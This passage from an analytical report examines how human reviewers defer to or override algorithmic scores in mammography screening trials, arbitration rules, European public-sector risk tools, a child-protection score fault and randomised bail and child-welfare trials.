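ScreenTrustCAD was an earlier Swedish study of 55,581 women in which the AI assessed scans that radiologists also read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the radiologists as blinded to the AI's results. Scans that the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them. Hernström and colleagues add that the two radiologists at that meeting had access to the AI's information. The final decisions were therefore not independent of the AI's output, although the radiologists' initial readings were.

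Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, give the number of cancers that each combination found:

| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

If the 269 cancers include every one found by the AI or either radiologist, these totals imply that 227 were found by both the AI and at least one radiologist, 19 only by the AI, and 23 only by the radiologists. The capture–recapture formula then gives a total of 250 × 246 / 227, or about 271 cancers, so all three missed only about two.

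Interval cancers suggest that this estimate is much too low. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, 55,581 women would have about 86 interval cancers, and radiologists reviewing the earlier mammograms would judge 12 to 30 of them to have been missed. The consensus meeting may have dismissed a few cancers that someone had flagged, but most of the gap is probably due to cancers that are hard for both people and software to see.

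Comparing several methods on the same women makes small differences easier to detect, but it prevents a comparison of interval cancers. If the second radiologist finds a cancer that the first radiologist and the AI both missed, the woman gets treatment, so nobody can observe what would have happened without that radiologist. MASAI could compare interval cancers because each woman had only one kind of screening.

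In GEMINI, the Grampian study, neither the first two readers nor the arbitrator saw the AI's output. The AI therefore had no influence on the routine process, which missed the 11 extra cancers that the AI found. Four of the 11 had gone to arbitration, so at least one reader had suspected something before an arbitrator decided against a call-back.

Two or three senior readers then reviewed the 1,345 scans that the AI had flagged but the routine process had passed. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of them. de Vries and colleagues take these short review times as evidence that the reviewers were willing to overrule the AI. More than half of the dismissals followed a check of older mammograms that showed no notable change. But colleagues had already decided against recall for every one of these scans, and the reviewers might have dismissed the AI's flags partly because they were anchored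 on that decision. Follow-up will show how many of the 1,290 women they did not call back had cancer.

GEMINI also simulated ways of saving work. In one, a second radiologist reads a scan only if the first radiologist or the AI recommends a call-back. This would have cut reading by 37% without missing any of the 106 cancers that routine screening found, although with so few cancers the true share missed could still be about 3%. Adding the AI's extra flags would have raised the number of cancers found by 10.4% and cut reading by up to 31%. The main weakness is that the radiologists were working under the old system. A first reader who knew that no colleague would look at most of the scans she passed might become more careful, or she might rely on the AI to catch what she missed. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully capture such changes.

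### Scans that no radiologist reads

The Córdoba study went furthest in removing human readers. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, scans that the software classed as low risk, about two-thirds of the total, counted as normal without a human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto doesn't specify when the AI's marks appeared or whether the radiologists saw a score.

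The same women also had standard double-blind reading, so none of them depended on the software alone. Two people read every scan the AI excluded, which checked far more of its exclusions than the random samples described earlier. Any cancer these readers found among the low-risk scans would count against the AI strategy, but a cancer they also missed would stay hidden until symptoms or a later scan revealed it.

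The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading, and cut the radiologists' work by 63.6%. Call-backs rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, about seven more for each extra cancer found. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that, under its usual rules, the programme has no arbitration and calls a woman back if either reader asks for it. These rules may make the programme prone to call-backs.

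With the low-risk scans removed, radiologists also know that the remaining ones are more likely to show cancer. Of the scans they read under the AI strategy, they called back roughly 15%, and about 2% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.6% under standard reading. People tend to miss rare things. Gommers quotes vision researchers Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans: "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it". Some of the improvement could therefore come from radiologists expecting cancer more often, which would happen even if they never saw a score or a mark.

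MASAI used the same software version, and its results give a rough idea of what the unread scans might contain. In the safety analysis, 30,464 of the 39,996 women in the AI group had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, out of 244 in the whole group. Leaving those scans unread would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining work and missed those six cancers. But that count includes only cancers that were each found by a single radiologist who could see the low score.

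### Good overall results and independent readers

These studies tested whole workflows, each with its own software, thresholds, staff and rules, so their results don't combine well into a general verdict on AI. MASAI provides good evidence that one Swedish centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, could nearly halve its reading workload without a large increase in interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study and got a 13% increase in cancers found, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The reviewers advise against using that figure because the three trials addressed different questions.

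A workflow can find more cancers even if its readers lean heavily on the AI. Suppose 100 screened women have cancer, and the AI gives 80 of them a high score and 20 a low one. These numbers are invented, but the totals are close to MASAI's:

| | High score (80 cancers) | Low score (20 cancers) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists without AI | 66 | 8 | 74 |
| Radiologists who see the score | 77 | 3 | 80 |

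In the second row, sensitivity rises from 74% to 80%, but the share of the AI's misses that readers catch falls from 40% to 15%. A hospital would reasonably prefer the second row, although its readers would be less able to make up for any decline in the AI's performance. The ten readers in the earlier experiment by Taib and colleagues showed a similar pattern on cancers that the AI had missed.

Lång and colleagues argue that seeing the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias in MASAI, because the rate of false alarms stayed the same. This is some evidence that radiologists did not simply accept the AI's suspicions. They also called back only 38.9% of the scans that the AI placed in its highest-risk category, although they were told to call back all of these except obvious false alarms. But a radiologist who trusts low scores too much misses cancers and raises fewer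 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can't be used to detect that kind of deference. The rate could even stay the same when radiologists defer to both high and low scores, if extra false alarms on high-scoring scans offset the reduction on low-scoring ones.

Another comparison is mildly reassuring about deference to the AI. According to Lång and colleagues, the same software gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that screening found in earlier studies. If that also held for the 203 cancers in the control group at the time of the safety analysis, between 20 and 26 of them would have had lower scores. In the AI group, which was almost exactly the same size, radiologists found 36 cancers with lower scores, even though only one person had read each of those scans. However, 30 of the 36 had scores of 8 or 9, for which the AI also supplied marks. Deference is most likely at scores from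 1 to 7, where the reader sees a reassuring score and no marks, and there is no control figure to compare with the six cancers found in that range.

The researchers could obtain one by running the original version of the AI on the control group's scans. They never did this, but they plan to store the trial's mammograms to test updated software on them. The results would show how many cancers with scores from 1 to 7 the control group's radiologists found without seeing a score. If they found many more than six, the low scores, or the loss of the second reader, had probably led radiologists in the AI group to miss cancers they would otherwise have caught. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may also come to rely on the AI more as they get used to it, so a programme that adopts this workflow would need to repeat the comparison, with some scans that radiologists read without seeing a score.

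## How disagreements are settled

Settling disagreements between reviewers is called adjudication, or arbitration in breast-screening programmes. When two readers disagreed about a mammogram, the Dutch programme in the blinding study called the woman back, the Scottish one asked an arbitrator, and ScreenTrustCAD held a consensus meeting. Equally skilled readers can produce very different results depending on which rule is used.

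### What each rule costs

The hypothetical employer's two blind reviewers would disagree on about 638 of the 6,000 rejected applications. The table shows what happens under five rules if every reviewer judges independently, misses 20% of suitable applicants and wrongly passes 5% of unsuitable ones.

| Rule | Wrong exclusions left, of 300 | Unsuitable people passed, of 5,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can pass someone | 12 | 556 |
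| Both must agree to pass someone | 108 | 14 |
| The two discuss it | 12 to 108 | 14 to 556 |
| A third blind reviewer decides | 31 | 41 |
| A panel of three new reviewers votes | 22 | 18 |

Discussion has a wide range of results because they depend on who gives way. If the reviewer who was right always won the argument, the employer would get the best figure in each column. In practice, a junior reviewer may give way to a senior one regardless of who is right. Using a third reviewer adds 638 readings, and using the panel adds about 1,900. The panel's figures also assume that its members vote before they talk to each other.

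Calling back every woman whom either reader flags is bound to produce more false alarms, according to ECIBC, the European Commission's breast cancer initiative. Arbitration reduces these, but Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) warned in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* that a panel may miss some lesions that later prove malignant. A programme can limit that risk by arbitrating only the doubtful cases. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found that sending disagreements over slightly suspicious findings to a third reader reduced call-backs without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity.

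### Cases that never reach an adjudicator

Every rule in the table leaves at least 12 wrong exclusions, because both reviewers rejected those 12 people and there was no disagreement to settle. If the reviewers had seen the filter's label and deferred to it on the same half of the pile, they would both have wrongly rejected the same 156 people, and even a perfect adjudicator couldn't have recovered any of them.

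Guidance from the NHS Breast Screening Programme says that an arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading". English screening services choose their own arbitration policy. Some arbitrate even when both readers want to call the woman back, to reduce false alarms. The guidance doesn't suggest arbitrating when both readers pass the scan, except perhaps when the woman has reported a symptom.

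Anchoring between readers also reduces the number of cases that reach arbitration. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, second readers who can see the first reader's decision appear to copy some of the decisions to call women back. Because the two readers then agree, those cases bypass arbitration, and more healthy women return for tests. Blinding the second reader may therefore reduce call-backs in a programme that arbitrates disagreements, although it increased them in the Dutch programme that called back every disputed case. The NHS software has an option for blind reading, but according to the guidance, the accompanying paperwork may still reveal the first reader's decision.

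In literature reviews, a senior author often settles disagreements. For *Knowledge user involvement is still uncommon in published rapid reviews* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Ledinger and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people independently screened a third of the 2,493 records. They agreed so well (a kappa of 0.93) that the team replaced one person in each pair with an AI tool for the rest, and the principal investigator settled any disagreements between the person and the tool. The kappa measured only how well the people agreed with each other. The principal investigator had also taken part in the pilot screening, so she may sometimes have settled disagreements between the tool and herself.

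### An AI second reader at two NHS centres

The most detailed evidence on settling disagreements between a person and a model comes from Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres and excluded about 9%, mostly because the software couldn't process them. For the remaining 45,602 women, they compared the original decisions of both human readers with a version that kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with that of an AI tool made by Google.

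Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under their own centre's rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every proposed call-back. The arbitrators looked first at the current and earlier mammograms, then at the first reader's notes together with either the second reader's notes or the AI's marks, so they always knew when they were judging an AI.

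Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the other centre. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a simulation based on 122,969 past examinations, found a smaller effect, with the share of scans going to consensus rising from 8.8% to 10.4%.

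Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would save 40% of reading time if an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. They seem to have divided the saving by the time spent on ordinary readings alone. If the total also includes the arbitrations already needed with two human readers, the saving is about 34%. Including the scans that the AI can't process, which two people would still have to read, lowers it to about 31%.

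The women's records covered 39 months after the scan, so the study could count cancers that the original service had missed. For each arrangement, the table shows the share of women with cancer who were flagged before arbitration, the share who were called back after it, and the specificity at each stage.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
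|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arrangement had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that were found later, compared with 51 for two people. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, so most of the AI's apparent advantage in early detection had gone. Across all 723 cancers, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The result met the study's target of showing that AI was no more than five percentage points worse on either sensitivity or specificity.

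Some of the loss probably comes from inconsistency between arbitrators. Even when both readers were human, the new arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352 women whom the original service had called back and found to have cancer. The original service had passed the 21 women with later cancers whom the new arbitrators called back.

### Were the arbitrators right to overrule the AI?

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. Of these, 13 had cancers that the original service found at that screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers that the next screening found. Some of these were probably lost chances to treat cancer earlier. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and the AI had marked the right place in 44 of them. In 24 of those 44, it had made no other marks that could have distracted the arbitrators.

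In another 36 of the 84, however, the AI had marked only the wrong place. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one correctly. Arbitrators had good reason to reject a box around healthy tissue, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. Counting such a flag as a correct detection overstates the AI's accuracy. A call-back might still have led doctors to the cancer, but finding nothing at the marked spot might also have reassured them.

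The arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. If the centres had called back everyone the AI flagged, they would have called back the 93 women with cancer but also those 2,307 healthy women, or about 25 for each cancer. Blind reading in the Dutch study led to about five extra call-backs per extra cancer found. Overruling the AI was therefore usually sensible, and giving its flags more weight would mean calling back many more healthy women. It would be better to help arbitrators recognise the 44 well-placed marks.

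Some details suggest why they didn't. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with AI. The AI doesn't use earlier mammograms, but the arbitrators may have seen from them that a suspicious area hadn't changed for years. The AI also made more than twice as many false marks per woman in this group as among women with cancer generally. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study, and by the end 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" it.

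Many of the paper's authors work for Google, although the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the study. Google has an interest in the view that arbitrators discarded good detections, and the paper recommends clearer explanations and greater acceptance by readers, along with improvements to the tool. But it also reports the misplaced marks in detail, which greatly strengthens the case for the arbitrators.

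### Whether the source of a flag matters

The arbitrators in Warren's study always knew which opinions came from the AI, so the study can't show whether they would have treated the same marks differently if they had come from a colleague. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, looked at how the Swedish consensus meetings handled flags from different readers.

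| Who flagged the scan | Scans flagged | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| The AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

(These cancers add up to 235, fewer than the 269 in the trial's main results, so the two analyses evidently counted differently.)

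The meetings called back a larger share of women when two radiologists had flagged the scan than when one radiologist and the AI had, even though the second group had nearly seven times as many detected cancers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that there was "a differential reliance on decision support" depending on whether it came from AI or a colleague. They think this may have reduced the AI's benefit. As in the experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, though, the AI's false alarms may have been easier to recognise.

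In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as a third reader. Scans that any of the three flagged went to a consensus meeting, where the panel could see the AI's output. Adding the AI raised the number of scans discussed from 1,403 to 2,264 and call-backs from 689 to 838. Of the 115 cancers found, ten were in scans that only the AI had flagged. The paper counts only the cancers that this process found, so it reports a sensitivity of 100% for the three readers together.

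The German panel called back 149 of the 861 women whom only the AI had flagged, or 17%, nearly four times the Swedish share. It found cancer in 7% of those it called back, compared with 22% in Sweden. Both panels found about one cancer for every 100 women flagged only by the AI. The Swedish panel's scepticism may therefore have spared many healthy women a call-back without missing many cancers, although the two studies used different software and screened different populations.

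The AI and the radiologists in the German study also missed different kinds of cancer. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative.

### Disagreement as a warning

When a reviewer disagrees with the model, software can also prompt the reviewer to look again before the case reaches an adjudicator. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system whose "safety net" warns radiologists when they are about to mark a scan as normal that the AI has rated highly suspicious. Among 260,739 examinations with AI support, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 call-backs and 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least 9% of all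 warnings concerned a woman with cancer. The counts don't show how many cancers were among the 1,156 warnings that radiologists dismissed.

Disagreements in the other direction were much less productive. Radiologists sent 8,032 scans that the AI had classed as normal to consensus meetings, which called back 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Dropping these cases would save work, but human readers would lose the chance to catch cancers that the AI missed, which is part of why they are there.

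The same study allows a rough comparison, missing from MASAI, between radiologists who see a reassuring AI result and radiologists who don't. Radiologists in the control group, who worked without AI support, found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI would have classed as normal. Radiologists with AI support found 20 among 154,891, a little over half the rate. This could mean that they deferred to the "normal" label, but radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these scans to consensus, so those with AI support don't seem to have simply accepted it. The study didn't randomise women, the two groups differed in how many scans the AI classed as normal, and with only 45 cancers, chance could also explain part of the gap.

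### A fresh reviewer who sees neither answer

One proposal for reducing anchoring is to send each disagreement between a person and a model to a new reviewer who sees neither answer. Many clinical trials use a related procedure. For example, a committee of specialists decides whether a patient had a heart attack from records that don't reveal the patient's treatment. This keeps hopes for the treatment from influencing the verdict, but the records may still show the local doctor's diagnosis, which corresponds to the first reviewer's answer. The committee also often sees only the events that local doctors report, so it can't catch any they missed.

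There seems to be no direct test of the proposal for human–model disagreements, but arithmetic gives a rough estimate of its effects. The employer's first blind reviewer disagrees with the filter on 525 of the 6,000 rejections, which include 240 suitable people and 285 unsuitable ones. An equally skilled fresh reviewer who sees neither answer would pass 192 of the 240 and 14 of the 285. If she saw the filter's "reject" and deferred to it half the time, she would pass only 96 and 7. Hiding the answers therefore doubles the number of suitable people who get through. But all 240 would get through if the employer accepted the first reviewer's decisions, so adding the fresh reviewer avoids 271 interviews with unsuitable people but excludes 48 suitable ones. An employer mainly worried about wrong exclusions might do better without her.

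The proposal is less promising for mammograms, where the hard part is often noticing a faint lesion. In Warren's study, two human readers together flagged only 15% of the interval cancers. A third reader who saw no marks would probably overlook most of those the AI had found. A job application is easier because a careful reader will see all the relevant text, though she may still fail to understand an unfamiliar job title.

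For scans, the adjudicator could instead record a judgment, then see the marked areas without learning who marked them, and record a second judgment. Warren's arbitrators looked at the mammograms before they saw any opinions, but they recorded only a final joint decision, so the study can't show whether they had noticed some of the 93 cancers themselves and then changed their minds.

Another option is to collect the third opinion before anyone knows it will be needed. Coolen, Lameijer and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporation of the technologist’s opinion for arbitration of discrepant assessments among radiologists*, studied 99,013 mammograms that a technologist had interpreted before two radiologists read them blind. They examined whether the technologist's opinion could help decide cases where the radiologists disagreed. An opinion formed this early can't be influenced by the radiologists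 or by the knowledge that the case is disputed, but someone has to give a third opinion on every scan.

A new reviewer who receives only disputed cases will soon realise that somebody wanted to pass each one. The employer could disguise this by mixing its 525 disputed applications with 475 chosen at random from those that both the filter and the first reviewer had rejected. About five of the 475 would have been wrongly rejected, and the new reviewer would find about four of them. These would be the only applications wrongly rejected by both that this adjudication could recover, and the employer could use them to estimate roughly how many remained.

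## Records of deployed public systems

Unlike the short experiments described earlier, the records of public bodies cover years of real decisions, in which officials used a score to help decide who would get police protection, job training or a visit from a social worker. Those officials were sometimes overworked, and some had to explain to a supervisor why they disagreed with the software. But the records rarely include the right answer for each case, or a comparison group of officials who didn't see the score.

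### Override rates in three European systems

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch. Clerks could refuse the resulting category, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. This was mostly because they lacked time to consider the decision in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors. Appeals couldn't expose the remaining errors because, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, profiled people had no right of appeal.

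Spain's VioGén system scores the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, based on her answers to questions from the police. Officers can raise a score that seems too low, but they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that VioGén was still in use in January 2025, when the government announced a major overhaul.

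RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff make the final decision, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that RisCanvi was still in use in early 2025, with an update planned for that year. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or it had expired. An override rate leaves out these cases because there was no current score to override.

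### What an override rate can't show

All three systems had few overrides, which could mean that the scores were good or that nobody checked them properly. Suppose the invented employer's reviewer catches 80% of the wrong exclusions she reads and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never puts back an unsuitable applicant. The table shows very different situations in which she would have the same override rate.

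| Wrong exclusions among 6,000 rejections | What the reviewer does | Override rate | Wrong exclusions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Reads every application | 1% | 15 |
| 1,500 | Reads one in 20 and approves the other rejections | 1% | 1,440 |
| 1,500 | Reads every application | 20% | 300 |
| 75 | Puts back one applicant in five at random | 20% | 60 |

In the last row, the reviewer also sends 1,185 unsuitable people forward, so a high override rate doesn't prove good oversight. The Spanish police's 5% override rate is equally ambiguous. With the employer's usual 300 wrong exclusions, a perfect reviewer would override exactly 5% of the rejections, but so would a reviewer who put back 300 people at random and rescued only about 15 of those wrongly excluded.

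Changes in how often reviewers raise the software's scores can be more informative than the overall rate. According to a passage in the AI Incident Database, Spanish officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked. The software doesn't become more accurate when officers are busy, so unless busy periods bring different cases, some women probably keep a low score that an officer with more time would have raised.

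Knowing how reviewers judge cases alone also helps in interpreting their agreement with a model. The researcher Castillo Ocaranza describes RisCanvi as comparable in accuracy to human experts but generally more lenient. Comparable accuracy would make frequent agreement unsurprising, but if experts working alone are stricter, they should disagree with RisCanvi fairly often, so near-total agreement would suggest some deference.

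An agency can also check whether staff override the model more often where it is known to be weak. Euronews (2024) reports that an audit found RisCanvi failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. If staff were correcting for this, they would raise these prisoners' scores more often than those of other prisoners.

Even a complete log of overrides could miss some human influence. In Poland and Spain, officials entered the answers used to calculate the score. An official who expected a bad result could have chosen a different answer where the question left room for judgment, and the log would have recorded the case as agreement with the score.

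### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study how child-protection hotline staff responded to wrong scores. The county had introduced a tool in August 2016 to help these staff decide which reports to investigate. The tool used administrative records to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home or reported again, and displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

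For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for information that was on file, so some families got the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that began before the tool was introduced. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because staff had no decision to make in those cases.

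Staff responded to the tool, but they didn't simply follow the score it displayed. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of cases that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Among cases that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

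This suggests that the chance of deferring to a wrong score, *a* in the earlier formula, was near zero, compared with about 0.45 for the mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the hotline staff had information the tool lacked. They knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records, whereas the radiologists and their software examined the same image. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired later would do as well.

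Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode wrong labels more often than right ones, but still investigated 57% of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller had said.

The fault affected families with information on file that the software could wrongly replace with zeros. Because this wasn't a randomised experiment, these families may have differed from others with the same displayed score. The "correct" score is only what the model would have predicted without the fault, so a decision that matched it wasn't necessarily right for the child.

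Some recalculated scores also differed because the records had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different person as the suspected abuser. An investigation could produce such information and so raise the recalculated score. Staff would then appear to have spotted an underestimate that their own investigation had created. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to affect scores as much as the fault did.

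The staff don't seem to have discovered the fault. They could avoid many of its consequences by judging each family on the other information they had, without suspecting that the score was wrong. This protected individual children but didn't alert anyone that the software needed repair.

The share of investigations in which social workers opened a case rose from 18% to 21% after the tool was introduced, though other changes over the period could have contributed. This share roughly measures precision, and it can't show what happened to children whose families nobody investigated.

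### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, could follow those children through hospital records. Their trial, unrelated to the hiring study with a similar title, included 4,681 children in a large Colorado county and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five people decided which families to investigate, and the researchers randomly chose the families for which a team could see an algorithm's score.

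The score ranged from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history and did not use the current allegation. The team heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, then discussed the case until everyone agreed.

When teams had access to the score, the children later did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect (p = 0.046). They also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.068). The share of children with the most extreme values on the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

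Access to the score didn't increase the number of investigations or the share of high-scoring children whom teams investigated. Teams with the tool seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Without the tool, uninvestigated children with the top score of 20 later had an average harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. With the tool, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.070). Teams with and without the tool declined to investigate high-scoring children about equally often, so counting disagreements with the score would not have revealed this improvement.

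A possible explanation comes from discussion notes, in which teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history let these teams spend more effort on how the current allegation fitted that history. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases.

The trial randomised access to the score, so it gives good evidence of what the score added to human judgment. It gives weaker evidence of what human judgment added to the score, because the law did not allow a group in which decisions were based on the score alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom staff had investigated but who fell outside that 30% would have been no worse off without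 the investigation. They then tried a range of possible benefits from investigating the children in the 30% whom staff had not investigated.

The abstract concludes that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The evidence is less decisive on child harm, because the combination did better than the score alone under assumptions the researchers consider realistic, but the difference could be due to chance. The case for human review is stronger on fairness, since relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated unaided.

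The score may also have corrected a human bias. When staff could not see the score, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. Access to the score largely removed this gap. The sample contained only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some comparison groups, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The researchers also excluded 544 children whose cases went to an overflow meeting where staff did not consult the tool. This is reasonable unless access to the score influenced which cases went there, because the remaining groups might then not be comparable.

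### Two bail trials

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone without requiring a cash payment. Many see the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or be arrested again. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in four Utah counties. In both trials, the researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the assessment. They also calculated its recommendation for the other cases, so they could count how often judges disagreed with it without having seen it.

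| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| First-arrest cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judge's decision differed, assessment hidden | 30% | 58% |
| Judge's decision differed, assessment shown | 24% | 52% |

Utah's override rate was more than twice Dane County's, yet showing the assessment reduced disagreement by about six percentage points in both places. The override rates mostly reflect how far the judges' usual decisions were from the recommendations. Utah judges tended to be harsher than the recommendations. When they could see the assessment, they set cash bail against a release recommendation in 46% of all cases. In 70% of Dane County's overrides, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail.

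Neither trial could observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released without it, the selective-labels problem described earlier. Ben-Michael and colleagues used randomisation to get around this when comparing the judge with and without the assessment. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then missed court or offended, or required cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The second kind of error can be written as:

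unnecessary cash bail = people who would have behaved if released − people released who did behave

The first number on the right is unknown, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. They can therefore calculate the difference in errors, but not the total for either group.

In Dane County, showing the judge the assessment made no significant difference to the accuracy of decisions. The recommendations alone would have been significantly less accurate than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent offences, mainly because they would have required more unnecessary cash bail. The judge's disagreements with the recommendations therefore seem to have been useful overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results as an illustration of their method.

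The comparison with the recommendations alone is also less exact, because the trial had no group in which the recommendations were applied automatically. When the formula recommended release but the judge set cash bail, nobody could see whether release would have gone well. This happened in only 7% to 9% of cases, so the researchers could still draw some conclusions by calculating the formula's best and worst possible results.

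Utah's judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and Imai and colleagues obtained the material the judges had seen. This makes it easier to adjust for the reasons behind a decision than in a court where the judge also hears from the defendant. Comparing outcomes directly would still be misleading. When judges saw the assessment and set cash bail despite its recommendation to release, 14.8% of the defendants were rearrested for a new offence within two years, compared with 11.8% of people whom both the judge and the formula would release. The judges may have recognised riskier people, but cash bail and time in jail can also change what someone does later.

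Imai and colleagues argue that predicting what happens after release is not enough to choose between release and cash bail. Bail might prevent one person from offending, make no difference to a second and make a third more likely to offend. A judge could therefore be right to release someone with a high risk score if bail would do no good. Which overrides count as mistakes also depends on how one weighs a needless bail order against a preventable crime, which is a question of values.

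Dyevre (2026) reviews the literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

An average over all judges can hide large differences between them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's in bail cases where the judges overrode its recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues group this work with studies that rely on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Researchers can then compare lenient judges with stricter ones, much as Lakkaraju and colleagues did in the bail research described earlier.

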